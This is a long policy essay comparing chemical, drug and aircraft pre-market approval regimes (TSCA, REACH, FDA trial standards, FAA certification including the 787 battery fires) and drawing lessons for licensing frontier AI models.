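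The EPA tried to speed up reviews with *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), a rule published that December that took effect the following month. It brought the agency's procedures into line with the 2016 law, including the duty to make a finding on every notice. Companies must now supply more detail at the start. If they send information later, the 90-day review period may restart, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. That gives companies a reason to file complete notices, but restarting the review period can also make the EPA look more punctual without getting a chemical to market any sooner.

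### The 2026 proposals to loosen the law

Two congressional committees released drafts in early 2026 that would change the burden of proof again. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would generally require the EPA to show that an unreasonable risk was "more likely than not" before restricting a new chemical on grounds of risk. If the agency missed a deadline, its administrator would have to explain why in writing, but the chemical would not go on sale automatically. But the draft would also make some restriction orders optional that are now compulsory. The EPA could then conclude that it knew too little about a chemical and still impose no limits, which might have much the same effect as allowing the chemical to be sold once the deadline passed.

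The Senate draft would put notices on faster or slower tracks based on their novelty and complexity. It would also create a "stewardship" pathway, in which a company could make a chemical only for the uses it had described, under an enforceable plan that bound everyone in the supply chain. Senator Alex Padilla objected that several provisions would let chemicals through unreviewed if an understaffed EPA missed a deadline. But *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026), published by Bergeson & Campbell, the law firm where Engler works, finds a route to market after a missed deadline only in the stewardship pathway.

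Padilla also attacked the "more likely than not" standard. He said it would prevent the EPA from regulating a chemical that the agency thought had a 45% chance of causing significant cancer in pregnant women. Engler replied that, before allowing a chemical without restrictions, the EPA currently wants something like 99% confidence that it will not cause harm. Neither number comes from the statute, whose terms "may present" and "not likely" allow a wide range of probabilities. The choice of threshold within that range can matter as much as which side has to produce the tests.

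Neither draft has become law. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, report that Congress postponed changes to TSCA as the midterm elections approached and extended the EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees but is unlikely to make more substantive changes.

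### "No data, no market" in the European Union

The EU's chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), came into force in 2007 and includes an article titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit data on it, with more required at higher tonnages.

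| Tonnes a year, per company | Main information added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, skin and eye irritation, a mutation test in bacteria, toxicity to algae and water fleas |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day repeated-dose study, screening for reproductive harm, short-term toxicity to fish, a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day repeated-dose study, tests for harm to the developing fetus, long-term toxicity to aquatic life |
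| 1,000 or more | Fuller reproductive studies and, in some cases, a cancer study |

The tiers keep the cost of testing roughly in proportion to the likely exposure. For some entries, a company can use analogues or computer models instead of a new experiment if it justifies them, and new tests on vertebrates are a last resort. For the larger animal studies, a company can register with a test proposal but must wait for ECHA's agreement before running the test.

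REACH is more lenient in practice than its slogan. ECHA normally has three weeks to check that a registration is complete, and it does not judge the quality of the studies at that stage. If the company hears no objection in that time, it may start production. ECHA later examines a selection of registrations more closely. In 2018 it found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of those it checked, although it had picked many of them because it suspected gaps. REACH therefore works better against companies that submit nothing than against those that submit poor evidence.

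### One untested product under each regime

Drug law has used both defaults. Under the 1938 act, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA blocked it. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, could hold up thalidomide only by repeatedly telling Merrell that its application was incomplete, because each resubmission started a new 60-day period. Since 1962, the FDA has had 180 days to approve a drug or offer the applicant a hearing, but the drug stays off the market if the agency is late.

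The permissive default still applies to a first trial in people, which can begin after 30 days unless the regulator objects. Such a trial usually involves a small number of closely watched volunteers, so a mistake at this stage is easier to contain than a mistake in approving a drug for sale.

Aircraft law has no date on which a design passes automatically. An application for a large airliner normally stays valid for five years. If the applicant needs longer, it can file again or ask for an extension, but it may then have to meet safety rules adopted since its original application, which can be stricter.

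Suppose a company files an accurate description of a new product but no test results, and no official judges whether the product is safe. The product's legal position would be as follows.

| Regime | Position once the period has ended |
|---|---|
| Drugs, 1938 to 1962 | Sale is lawful after 60 days, unless the FDA has refused the application or declared it incomplete |
| Drugs, since 1962 | Sale is unlawful, however long the FDA takes |
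| Aircraft | The design has no type certificate, so airlines cannot carry passengers in it |
| US chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | Production is lawful after 90 days, or up to 180 if the EPA extended the review |
| US chemicals, since 2016 | Production is unlawful until the EPA makes a finding |
| EU chemicals, one tonne a year or more | The registration fails the completeness check, and production is unlawful |

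If an official reviewed an application with no tests, the FDA would refuse the drug and the FAA would refuse the aircraft. The EPA might still let the company make the chemical under an order, perhaps without requiring new tests. Current TSCA requires the regulator to make a decision on a new chemical but doesn't necessarily require test data, whereas REACH requires the data but usually no decision. Modern drug law requires both, and the original TSCA required neither. The phrase "pre-market testing" doesn't specify either requirement, so a drafter has to say whether an application without tests is valid and whether a valid application succeeds if the regulator does nothing.

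### Release or refusal for a frontier model

If the default were release, a developer might file a description of its model and be free to release it after 30 days unless the regulator objected. Within that time, the regulator would have to get access to the model, choose and run tests, and justify any objection. If several developers filed in the same month, some models might get very little scrutiny. If the statute also required evidence that a model was dangerous before the regulator could demand evaluations, it would repeat a problem with the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, under which the EPA needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could require testing. The developer would know far more about the model than the regulator did, and would have little reason to look for evidence of danger.

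A missed deadline would matter most for a model whose weights the developer planned to publish. The EPA can restrict a chemical after production starts, and the FDA can have a drug withdrawn, though neither can undo harm already done. But a regulator that finished testing a model after its weights were published could do very little to restrict it.

If a model is refused unless the regulator approves it, the developer has good reason to submit convincing evidence early, and an overworked regulator can't let a dangerous model through just by failing to act. But delay hurts the developer much more than the regulator. If reviews took as long as most of those under TSCA, a model could be out of date before it was approved. Long reviews would also delay beneficial uses, such as finding and fixing software flaws.

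Refusal by default also lets officials block a company without giving a reason that a court can examine. A deadline can still be useful if missing it entitles the developer to a prompt court order requiring a decision, rather than to release the model. Even then, the deadline has to be realistic, since one that is too short may push reviewers into hasty approvals. The statute would also have to specify what evidence is sufficient, because a duty to prove that a model is safe enough amounts to a ban if nobody can agree on what would prove it.

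As a compromise modeled on TSCA's interim orders, a regulator could let a developer offer its model to vetted customers while tests continued, provided the developer ran the model on its own servers, monitored its use and did not release the weights. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when it limited Mythos to a handful of partner companies. The regulator could then require more evidence as access widened, much as REACH requires more data at higher tonnages. A small trial would require the least evidence, a service open to the public would require more, and publishing the weights would require the most.

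The default could vary in the same way. If a developer had filed complete results and the screening tests had found no dangerous abilities, the regulator's silence could permit release on the developer's own servers, where the regulator could still order the model's withdrawal. Publishing the weights would always need an explicit decision. So would any public release of a model that could, for example, break into well-defended computer networks, because withdrawing it later would not reverse attacks already carried out with it.

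## Setting a broad standard of proof: clinical trials for drugs

Applicants who must prove their case before selling a product need to know what counts as proof. Congress defined this for drugs in a single sentence of the 1962 amendments, which also ended sale by default. Applicants must provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, meaning evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The evidence is sufficient if such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude from it that the drug will do what its label claims.

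The sentence doesn't mention placebos, random assignment, statistical significance or the number of patients a trial needs. The FDA supplied those details in regulations and guidance documents. The regulations have legal force and describe what makes a trial adequate. The guidance documents explain how the agency currently interprets the law, often for a single disease. They aren't binding, so a company can propose a different method if it still meets the statute and the regulations.

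### What makes a trial adequate

Many patients recover on their own or feel better because they expect to. A trial has to separate the drug's effect from these influences. The FDA first published a rule on how to do this in 1970. A later edition, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010; 21 CFR 314.126), lists seven features of an adequate trial, each of which guards against a different error.

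| Feature | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| A clear statement of the trial's objectives and methods of analysis | Searching the results for something favourable and calling it the goal |
| A valid comparison with a control | Crediting the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway |
| Selection of patients who really have the disease | "Curing" people who were never ill |
| Assignment that makes the groups comparable, usually at random | Giving the drug to the healthier patients |
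| Measures against bias, such as blinding (hiding who received the drug) | Letting the hopes of patients, doctors or analysts affect the results |
| Well-defined and reliable measures of response | Counting vague or shifting impressions as improvement |
| An adequate analysis, including the effect of any early looks at the data | Mistaking chance, or a difference between the groups, for an effect of the drug |

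Besides a placebo, a company can compare the drug with another dose, no treatment, an established drug or the records of earlier patients. Some of these comparisons are harder to interpret. If a new drug does about as well as an established one, either both or neither may have worked in that trial. Past records are useful mainly when the course of the disease is very predictable or the drug's effect is obvious, as with a general anaesthetic.

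The regulation also requires the company to standardise the drug's identity, strength and purity, so that the results apply to a specific product. Uncontrolled studies can support an application, but the FDA can't approve a claim of effectiveness based on them alone, and it disregards isolated case reports. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to test the version of a model it planned to release and could not offer months of uneventful use by its own staff as proof.

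Poor execution can ruin a well-designed trial. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance issued in June, gives the example of a drug with effects so noticeable that patients can tell they are taking it. If the trial measures how far they can walk in six minutes, those patients may try harder.

A trial's endpoint, the outcome it measures, matters as much as its design. The FDA prefers clinical endpoints, which record how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint, such as a blood count, is often quicker to measure but only predicts a benefit. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo and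 counted deaths. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. Many AI evaluations resemble surrogate endpoints. For example, a model's score for attacking a practice computer network only predicts what it could do to a real one.

### The three phases

Human testing of a new drug normally has three phases, which usually run in order but may overlap. The participant numbers below come from the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, and the typical durations come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research.

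| Phase | Participants | Duration | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers | Several months | How does the body handle the drug, and what side effects appear as the dose rises? |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to two years | Does the drug seem to work against this disease, and what are its common short-term side effects? |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | One to four years | Do the benefits outweigh the risks, and what should the label tell doctors? |

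This order limits how many people take a drug before anyone knows much about it. It also eliminates most candidates. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25 to 30% from Phase 3. Multiplying those rates implies that about 6% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three phases. Companies abandon most of the others themselves, so the standard has much of its effect before they apply for FDA approval.

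Even good Phase 2 results do not reliably predict success in Phase 3. In 2017 the FDA published case studies of 22 products that had looked promising in Phase 2 but had disappointing Phase 3 results. In nearly all of these cases, the larger trial did not confirm that the product worked.

### How a second trial reduces false positives

Drug trials commonly use a one-sided significance level of 2.5%. If a drug has no effect, a trial at this level will still produce a favourable result by chance 2.5% of the time. The probability that two independent trials both mislead is

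0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

This is the probability that an ineffective drug passes. The share of passing drugs that are ineffective is a different figure, because it also depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter their final trials and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug. The expected results are as follows.

| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Effective drugs that pass | Ineffective drugs that pass | Ineffective share of all passes |
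|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.08% |
| 100 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

A second trial is most valuable when few of the candidate drugs work, but some effective drugs will fail it. The FDA accepts this reasoning in its 2026 draft and warns that one trial at the usual 2.5% level may not be enough when scientists poorly understand the disease and how the drug acts on it. A single trial with a much stricter threshold could give the same protection against chance, but the stricter threshold would not protect against bias.

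Multiplying the two rates assumes that the trials go wrong for unrelated reasons, but trials that share a flawed measurement can mislead in the same way. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019), an earlier draft of the guidance, explained that two trials of different design may therefore be more persuasive than an exact repeat. A second trial also reduces the danger from fraud or from an error at one site. For an AI model, tests by two teams using different methods would be more independent than the same benchmark run twice by one team.

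The calculation also fails if a company runs many trials and submits only the best two. With five trials of an ineffective drug, the chance that at least two look favourable is about 1 in 170. An application must therefore include the unfavourable studies, which the FDA considers alongside the favourable ones.

### What a clean safety record can show

Rare harms are harder to measure than benefits because a trial may be too small to include a single case. If a drug causes a serious reaction in a proportion p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

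(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate of that reaction could still be about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, about a thousand of them could have the reaction. Only patients who took the drug count, so if half of the 3,000 had received a placebo, the upper limit would be 1 in 500.

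Often only a small share of the patients in a drug's trials take it for a long time. For drugs meant for long-term treatment of conditions that don't threaten life, an international guideline used by the FDA recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. If none of those 100 has a particular reaction, its true rate over a year could still be 3%.

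Drug reviewers partly get around this limit by looking for milder warning signs. Drugs that left the market because of liver failure typically caused it in no more than 1 in 10,000 patients, so a company would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. But blood tests can reveal liver-cell damage combined with jaundice, and when a drug causes this combination, roughly a tenth of patients die or need a transplant. The FDA considers two such cases in a trial programme a strong warning. The pattern is called Hy's law after Hyman Zimmerman, the liver specialist who identified it from past cases.

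AI testing still lacks a comparable warning sign for catastrophic harm. The rule of three is also less reassuring for a model than for a drug, because it applies only if the test cases resemble later use, and an attacker may try thousands of prompts to find one that gets past a safeguard.

### Judging benefit against risk for a stated use

The FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions of use on the label, so a more dangerous drug needs a larger and more certain benefit. It does not require proof of absolute safety, because no trial can show that a risk is zero and such a rule would ban every drug.

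The FDA can make that judgement because it only has to consider the patients specified on the drug's label. In 1998 it approved thalidomide, which had caused thousands of birth defects, for a painful skin complication of leprosy. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Thalidomide was still just as dangerous to a fetus, but the FDA was now evaluating it as a treatment for a serious disease, under strict controls, rather than as a sedative for general use.

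The FDA requires a drug's effect to be clinically meaningful as well as statistically significant, and cites *Warner-Lambert v. Heckler*, a 1986 appeals court decision, in support. A trial with 10,000 patients in each group could find a statistically significant half-point fall in blood pressure, which would do an individual patient little good. The FDA may, however, accept even a small effect on survival.

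The agency also accepts more uncertainty when patients have a life-threatening disease and no good alternative. It may allow weaker evidence, such as a looser significance level or a comparison with past patients. The statutory standard stays the same, but the agency weighs the added uncertainty against the risk of rejecting or delaying an effective treatment, according to the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the notice announcing the June draft.

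### From two pivotal trials to one

A pivotal trial is one that a company relies on to prove that its drug works. The FDA generally interpreted the 1962 law as requiring at least two such trials, "each convincing on its own", though it sometimes accepted one large trial at many hospitals. The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 explicitly allowed the agency to accept one adequate trial plus "confirmatory evidence". By 2020, according to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market had only one pivotal trial.

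Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that the FDA would normally require one pivotal trial. Makary was FDA commissioner, and Prasad headed its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They argued that a second trial made most sense when companies tested substances with little reason to expect an effect. Researchers now often know how a drug works and can check whether it changes the body as expected. A pivotal trial can also cost $30 million to $150 million and take years.

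They also argued that counting trials can distract from their quality. Two trials that compare a new drug with an outdated treatment may be less informative than one that compares it with the best current treatment, and reviewers with only one trial to assess could examine its design more closely. They gave imatinib as an example of a drug that didn't need a second trial. This leukaemia drug was approved in 2001 based on blood counts, and national cancer statistics later showed a large change in deaths from the disease as doctors adopted it.

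Imatinib is an unusually favourable example because its effect was so large that almost any reasonable test would have found it. The new default matters more for drugs with modest effects, and AJMC expects it to affect mainly drugs for common diseases, because cancer and rare-disease drugs already often won approval with one trial. Encainide and flecainide also had a plausible mechanism and changed the heartbeat as doctors expected, but they killed patients. The FDA's estimate that only 25 to 30% of drugs get through Phase 3 also suggests that a good biological explanation often isn't enough, even allowing for drugs that fail because of side effects or cost.

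Former senior FDA officials also raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). BioSpace's *It’s Official* reports that the change had pushed out at least one high-ranking official. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills called for consistent standards for all new products. By contrast, BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) argues that the agency was mostly giving a name to what it already did and that the promised surge in drug development was unlikely. Prasad and Makary had already argued that defaults influence how companies and officials behave even when exceptions exist.

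The draft guidance in June was more cautious than the article. Like the article, it treats one trial plus confirmatory evidence as the default (Latham & Watkins, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026), but it requires either the trial to be "highly persuasive" or the other evidence to be "strong". A highly persuasive trial would typically measure an outcome such as death or irreversible harm, include a broad range of patients and show consistent results across important groups. Strong confirmatory evidence would generally come from other controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug at a different stage of the same cancer. The article listed mechanistic science and animal studies as possible confirmatory evidence without ranking them. Under the draft, such evidence would usually need to accompany a highly persuasive trial, although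 the FDA might be more flexible where, for example, a drug corrects the single genetic defect that causes a disease.

The draft makes a better case for one trial than the article does, because it would hold that trial to a higher standard when there is less other evidence. But the draft wouldn't bind the FDA even in final form. The agency's leaders were able to announce a new default in a medical journal, though Congress had not changed this part of the statute since 1997. A broad standard lets a regulator keep up with science, but it also lets the regulator's leaders relax the standard without a vote in Congress. If the drafter of an AI law wants a fixed minimum, such as two independent evaluations for the most dangerous abilities, the statute should specify it.

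### Why the FDA could enforce the phrase

Researchers had an experimental method before Congress wrote it into law. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis that assigned patients to treatment at random. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients who received the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 treated with bed rest alone. When the FDA defined an adequate trial in 1970, it could draw on features that scientists already accepted. Carpenter and Ezell add that the agency's standards developed along with pharmacology, and that cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, strongly influenced its idea of testing in phases.

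The shared method gave the FDA a definite standard to enforce. Under its *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations Part 4*, a company that wants a hearing to contest a decision about effectiveness must rely on studies that meet every requirement of section 314.126, unless the agency has granted a waiver. Testimonials from doctors are not enough. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in 1973, in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*, though it found that the company had submitted enough evidence to get a hearing.

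Measurable endpoints made it possible to apply the standard to particular diseases. The FDA has issued many guidance documents to help companies choose endpoints, and a company can discuss its plan with reviewers before starting Phase 3. Companies can also learn what the agency accepts from decades of its decisions, including a review of drugs approved before 1962. For example, the maker of a new blood pressure drug can look up what evidence the FDA required for earlier ones, and can cite those cases if the agency asks for more.

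A law requiring "adequate and well-controlled evaluations" of frontier models would start with much less to build on than the drug standard did. Developers and regulators could probably agree that testers should write down their methods in advance and compare the model with something, such as an older model or people working without AI. But they would have few agreed endpoints for catastrophic harm and no past decisions on how good a result had to be. Until the regulator had both, a developer could not easily predict a refusal, and a court would have little basis for judging whether the refusal was reasonable.

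## Setting detailed requirements and agreed methods: aircraft type certification

Aircraft manufacturers get much more detailed instructions than drug companies. Congress defined the proof required for drugs in one sentence, but the FAA's standards for large airliners, Part 25 of its regulations, contain hundreds of separate requirements covering everything from stall speeds to aisle widths. The FAA and the applicant also agree in advance on what evidence will show that the design meets each requirement, although for the 787's batteries they agreed on the wrong tests.

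### From application to certificate

The legal steps are in the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, and the FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes who does what at each stage. The company briefs the FAA on its design and applies for a type certificate. The application can be short, but it must include a three-view drawing of the aircraft and whatever preliminary data the company has.

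The FAA then establishes the certification basis, the list of requirements for that design. It normally starts from the rules in force on the date of application, so the FAA can't keep changing the requirements while engineers are designing the aircraft. The applicant may choose to meet later amendments. For the 787, the basis was Part 25 through its 117th amendment, except for two provisions on emergency exits and lighting, for which a slightly earlier version applied.

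The FAA can adjust the certification basis to fit the design. If a novel or unusual feature falls outside the existing rules, the agency writes a special condition, which must aim for the same level of safety as those rules. It can also grant an exemption, or accept a design that does not meet a rule if other features compensate.

Next, the applicant drafts certification plans, which list the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show that it meets each regulation. These are called means of compliance. The FAA often describes an acceptable means in an advisory circular, but the circular isn't binding and the applicant can propose a different one. One of Boeing's means of compliance for the 787 was a wing strength test. In March 2010, engineers loaded the wings to 150% of the highest load expected in service, and the tips rose about 25 feet.

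The applicant must carry out all the necessary tests and let the FAA run its own. Inspectors check that the test aircraft matches the drawings, and the applicant needs permission to change the aircraft before the FAA's test. An AI regulator could enforce a similar freeze by comparing the hashes of the model it tested and the model the developer released.

The applicant shows compliance by submitting its design, test reports and calculations, with a signed statement that it has complied. The FAA then makes a separate finding that the design meets the requirements, though it delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' staff. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, so it can refuse a design that meets every listed requirement but has a danger the list doesn't cover. If both findings are favourable, the applicant is legally entitled to the type certificate. To mass-produce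 the aircraft, the company also needs a production certificate, for which the FAA audits its factory and quality controls.

### How the agreed tests missed a battery fire

Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787. The FAA had written its battery rules for older types, and had added rules for nickel-cadmium batteries in the 1970s only after a series of fires and failures. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007), makers of phones and electric vehicles had already found that lithium-ion batteries could ignite when overcharged, and some of these batteries contained a flammable liquid.

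The FAA replaced four paragraphs of the existing rules with nine special conditions. The second required the design to rule out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", known as thermal runaway. Others required automatic control of charging, limits on toxic gas and a warning to the crew if a vital battery ran low. When the FAA published a draft for comment, a pilots' union asked it to require equipment for putting out a battery fire. The FAA replied that its conditions were meant to prevent such fires and left them unchanged.

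In January 2013, a battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another failed on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, traced the Boston fire to a short circuit in one of the battery's eight cells, which set off the others. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) reports that Boeing had expected a cell to vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

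The estimate was wrong partly because of a test in November 2006, which the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) describes. The battery's maker, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell of a preproduction battery to cause a short circuit. The cell vented smoke, but the failure did not spread. However, the battery lacked the electrical ground connection it would have on the aircraft, and the test took place at a typical temperature rather than the highest allowed. Boeing relied on the result, along with reliability data on a similar cell, to propose a certification plan with no test for internal short circuits. The FAA approved the plan in January 2007, eight months before it issued the special conditions. Boeing and the FAA both believed that only overcharging could cause thermal runaway.

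When the NTSB repeated the nail test in 2014 at the maximum temperature, all the cells failed. The JTSB, Japan's transport accident investigator, also concluded that leaving out the short-circuit test had been inappropriate.

The second condition identified the right hazard, but the means of compliance was flawed. The public could comment on the conditions but not on the certification plan. An AI law could fail in the same way if it correctly prohibited a dangerous outcome but let the developer and regulator privately agree on a test that omitted one cause of that outcome. Publishing the proposed tests, or at least sharing them with cleared outside experts, would give others a chance to notice the omission.

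Before the 787 could fly again, the FAA required Boeing to modify the battery so that a failure was less likely to spread, and to put it inside a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure would protect the aircraft even if a failure did spread.

### A fixed test and a safety objective

Some requirements prescribe the test itself. For an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats, the manufacturer must show that a full load of passengers and crew can get out within 90 seconds, in darkness and using no more than half the exits. At least 40% of the passengers must be female and at least 35% over 50, and some carry dolls in place of infants. In March 2006, Airbus got 873 people out of an A380 in 78 seconds. The FAA can instead accept a combination of analysis and smaller tests that provides equivalent evidence.

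A fixed test is easy to judge and lets the FAA hold every manufacturer to the same standard. But the test cabin has no smoke, the participants are in normal health and everyone knows the fire isn't real, so the result is a poor predictor of how long an actual evacuation would take.

Section 25.1309, which covers aircraft systems and equipment, sets a safety objective instead. The worse the effects of a failure would be, the rarer the failure must be. The regulation uses terms such as "extremely improbable", and the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives approximate numbers for them.

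| Severity | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Passenger distress, possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

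In addition, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. An objective like this can cover equipment invented after the FAA wrote the rule. But the applicant has to identify the possible failures and estimate their probabilities, and the FAA has to judge whether the estimates are credible.

Some of those estimates are impossible. The FAA exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from the probability requirement because too many different events can lead to an evacuation, and instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. The FAA also considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so specialists judge whether pilots will notice a failure and respond in time. Misuse of an AI model raises a similar problem because nobody can say how often people will attempt it or how skilled they will be. A regulator would probably have to prescribe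 tests for misuse, even if it set objectives for ordinary malfunctions.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure for catastrophic failures while certifying Concorde and drawing up later rules. In the 1960s, they put the rate of serious accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted systems to cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million hours.

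Adding up the probabilities of every possible catastrophic failure proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 of them and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted these numbers in 1982 and has kept them. The total accident rate from system failures depends on the assumption that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number chosen for convenience. If an aircraft had 500, each exactly at the limit, system failures would cause five times as many accidents as the British had intended.

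Even the original total allows more accidents than "one in a billion" suggests. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year for 25 years, for a total of 100 million hours. One possible failure at the limit has about a 10% chance of occurring in that time, but 100 such possibilities would cause ten accidents on average. The FAA says the numbers are not accident-rate goals. It kept them because aircraft designed to them, with backups and engineering judgement, have been acceptably safe in service. A low calculated probability isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

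### Why testing can't confirm the figure

A manufacturer could not confirm such a low rate by flying the aircraft. By the rule of three, it would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion. That would take one aircraft flying day and night about 340,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 more than 300 years. Test flights for a new airliner usually total a few thousand hours.

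For hardware, engineers can get around this by testing the parts separately. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail during a particular hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

Laboratories can measure a rate of 1 in 100,000, but multiplying the pumps' failure rates is valid only if the pumps fail independently. In 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew steered with the remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where 112 of the 296 people aboard died.

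Software is even harder to prove reliable. It fails when an input exposes a mistake that was there from the start, not because it wears out, so a second copy of the same program will fail in the same way. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the main ways of proving that a program was reliable enough for uses such as flight control and concluded that none of them could do it.

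One way to test a program is to run it until it fails, without examining its internal workings. If the program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Another method is to fix each bug, record how quickly the program improves and extrapolate. In one experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

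The third method is to have separate teams write different versions of the program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

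Later tests could not justify the assumption that versions fail independently, because the joint failures that matter are too rare to observe. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for a century and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would overestimate the system's reliability more than 300-fold. Butler and Finelli thought regulators had only two choices, neither very appealing. They could accept a much lower standard, or give up trying to measure whether software met the high one. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly found that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability could be justified scientifically.

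AI developers can run many more copies of a program than aircraft makers could, and a million copies would cut the 114 years to a little over one. But testers also have to decide whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli noted that this can take longer than producing the answer, which is a serious problem for a model whose answers only a specialist can check.

### How aviation manages without that proof

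Aviation regulators kept the high standard for software but stopped trying to measure compliance with it. According to the FAA's circular, exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical for complex systems. Regulators instead rely on development assurance (also called design assurance), which means controlling how engineers write and check the software. Developers usually comply by following DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the industry body RTCA. The more harm a failure could do, the more objectives they must meet.

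| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition must be shown to change a decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |

At the higher levels, engineers link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. They also work backwards to find any code that serves no requirement. People other than the authors do some of the checks.

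Suppose a level A program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has moved the lever. Three tests would be enough for that decision: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations but can need as few as 11 tests.

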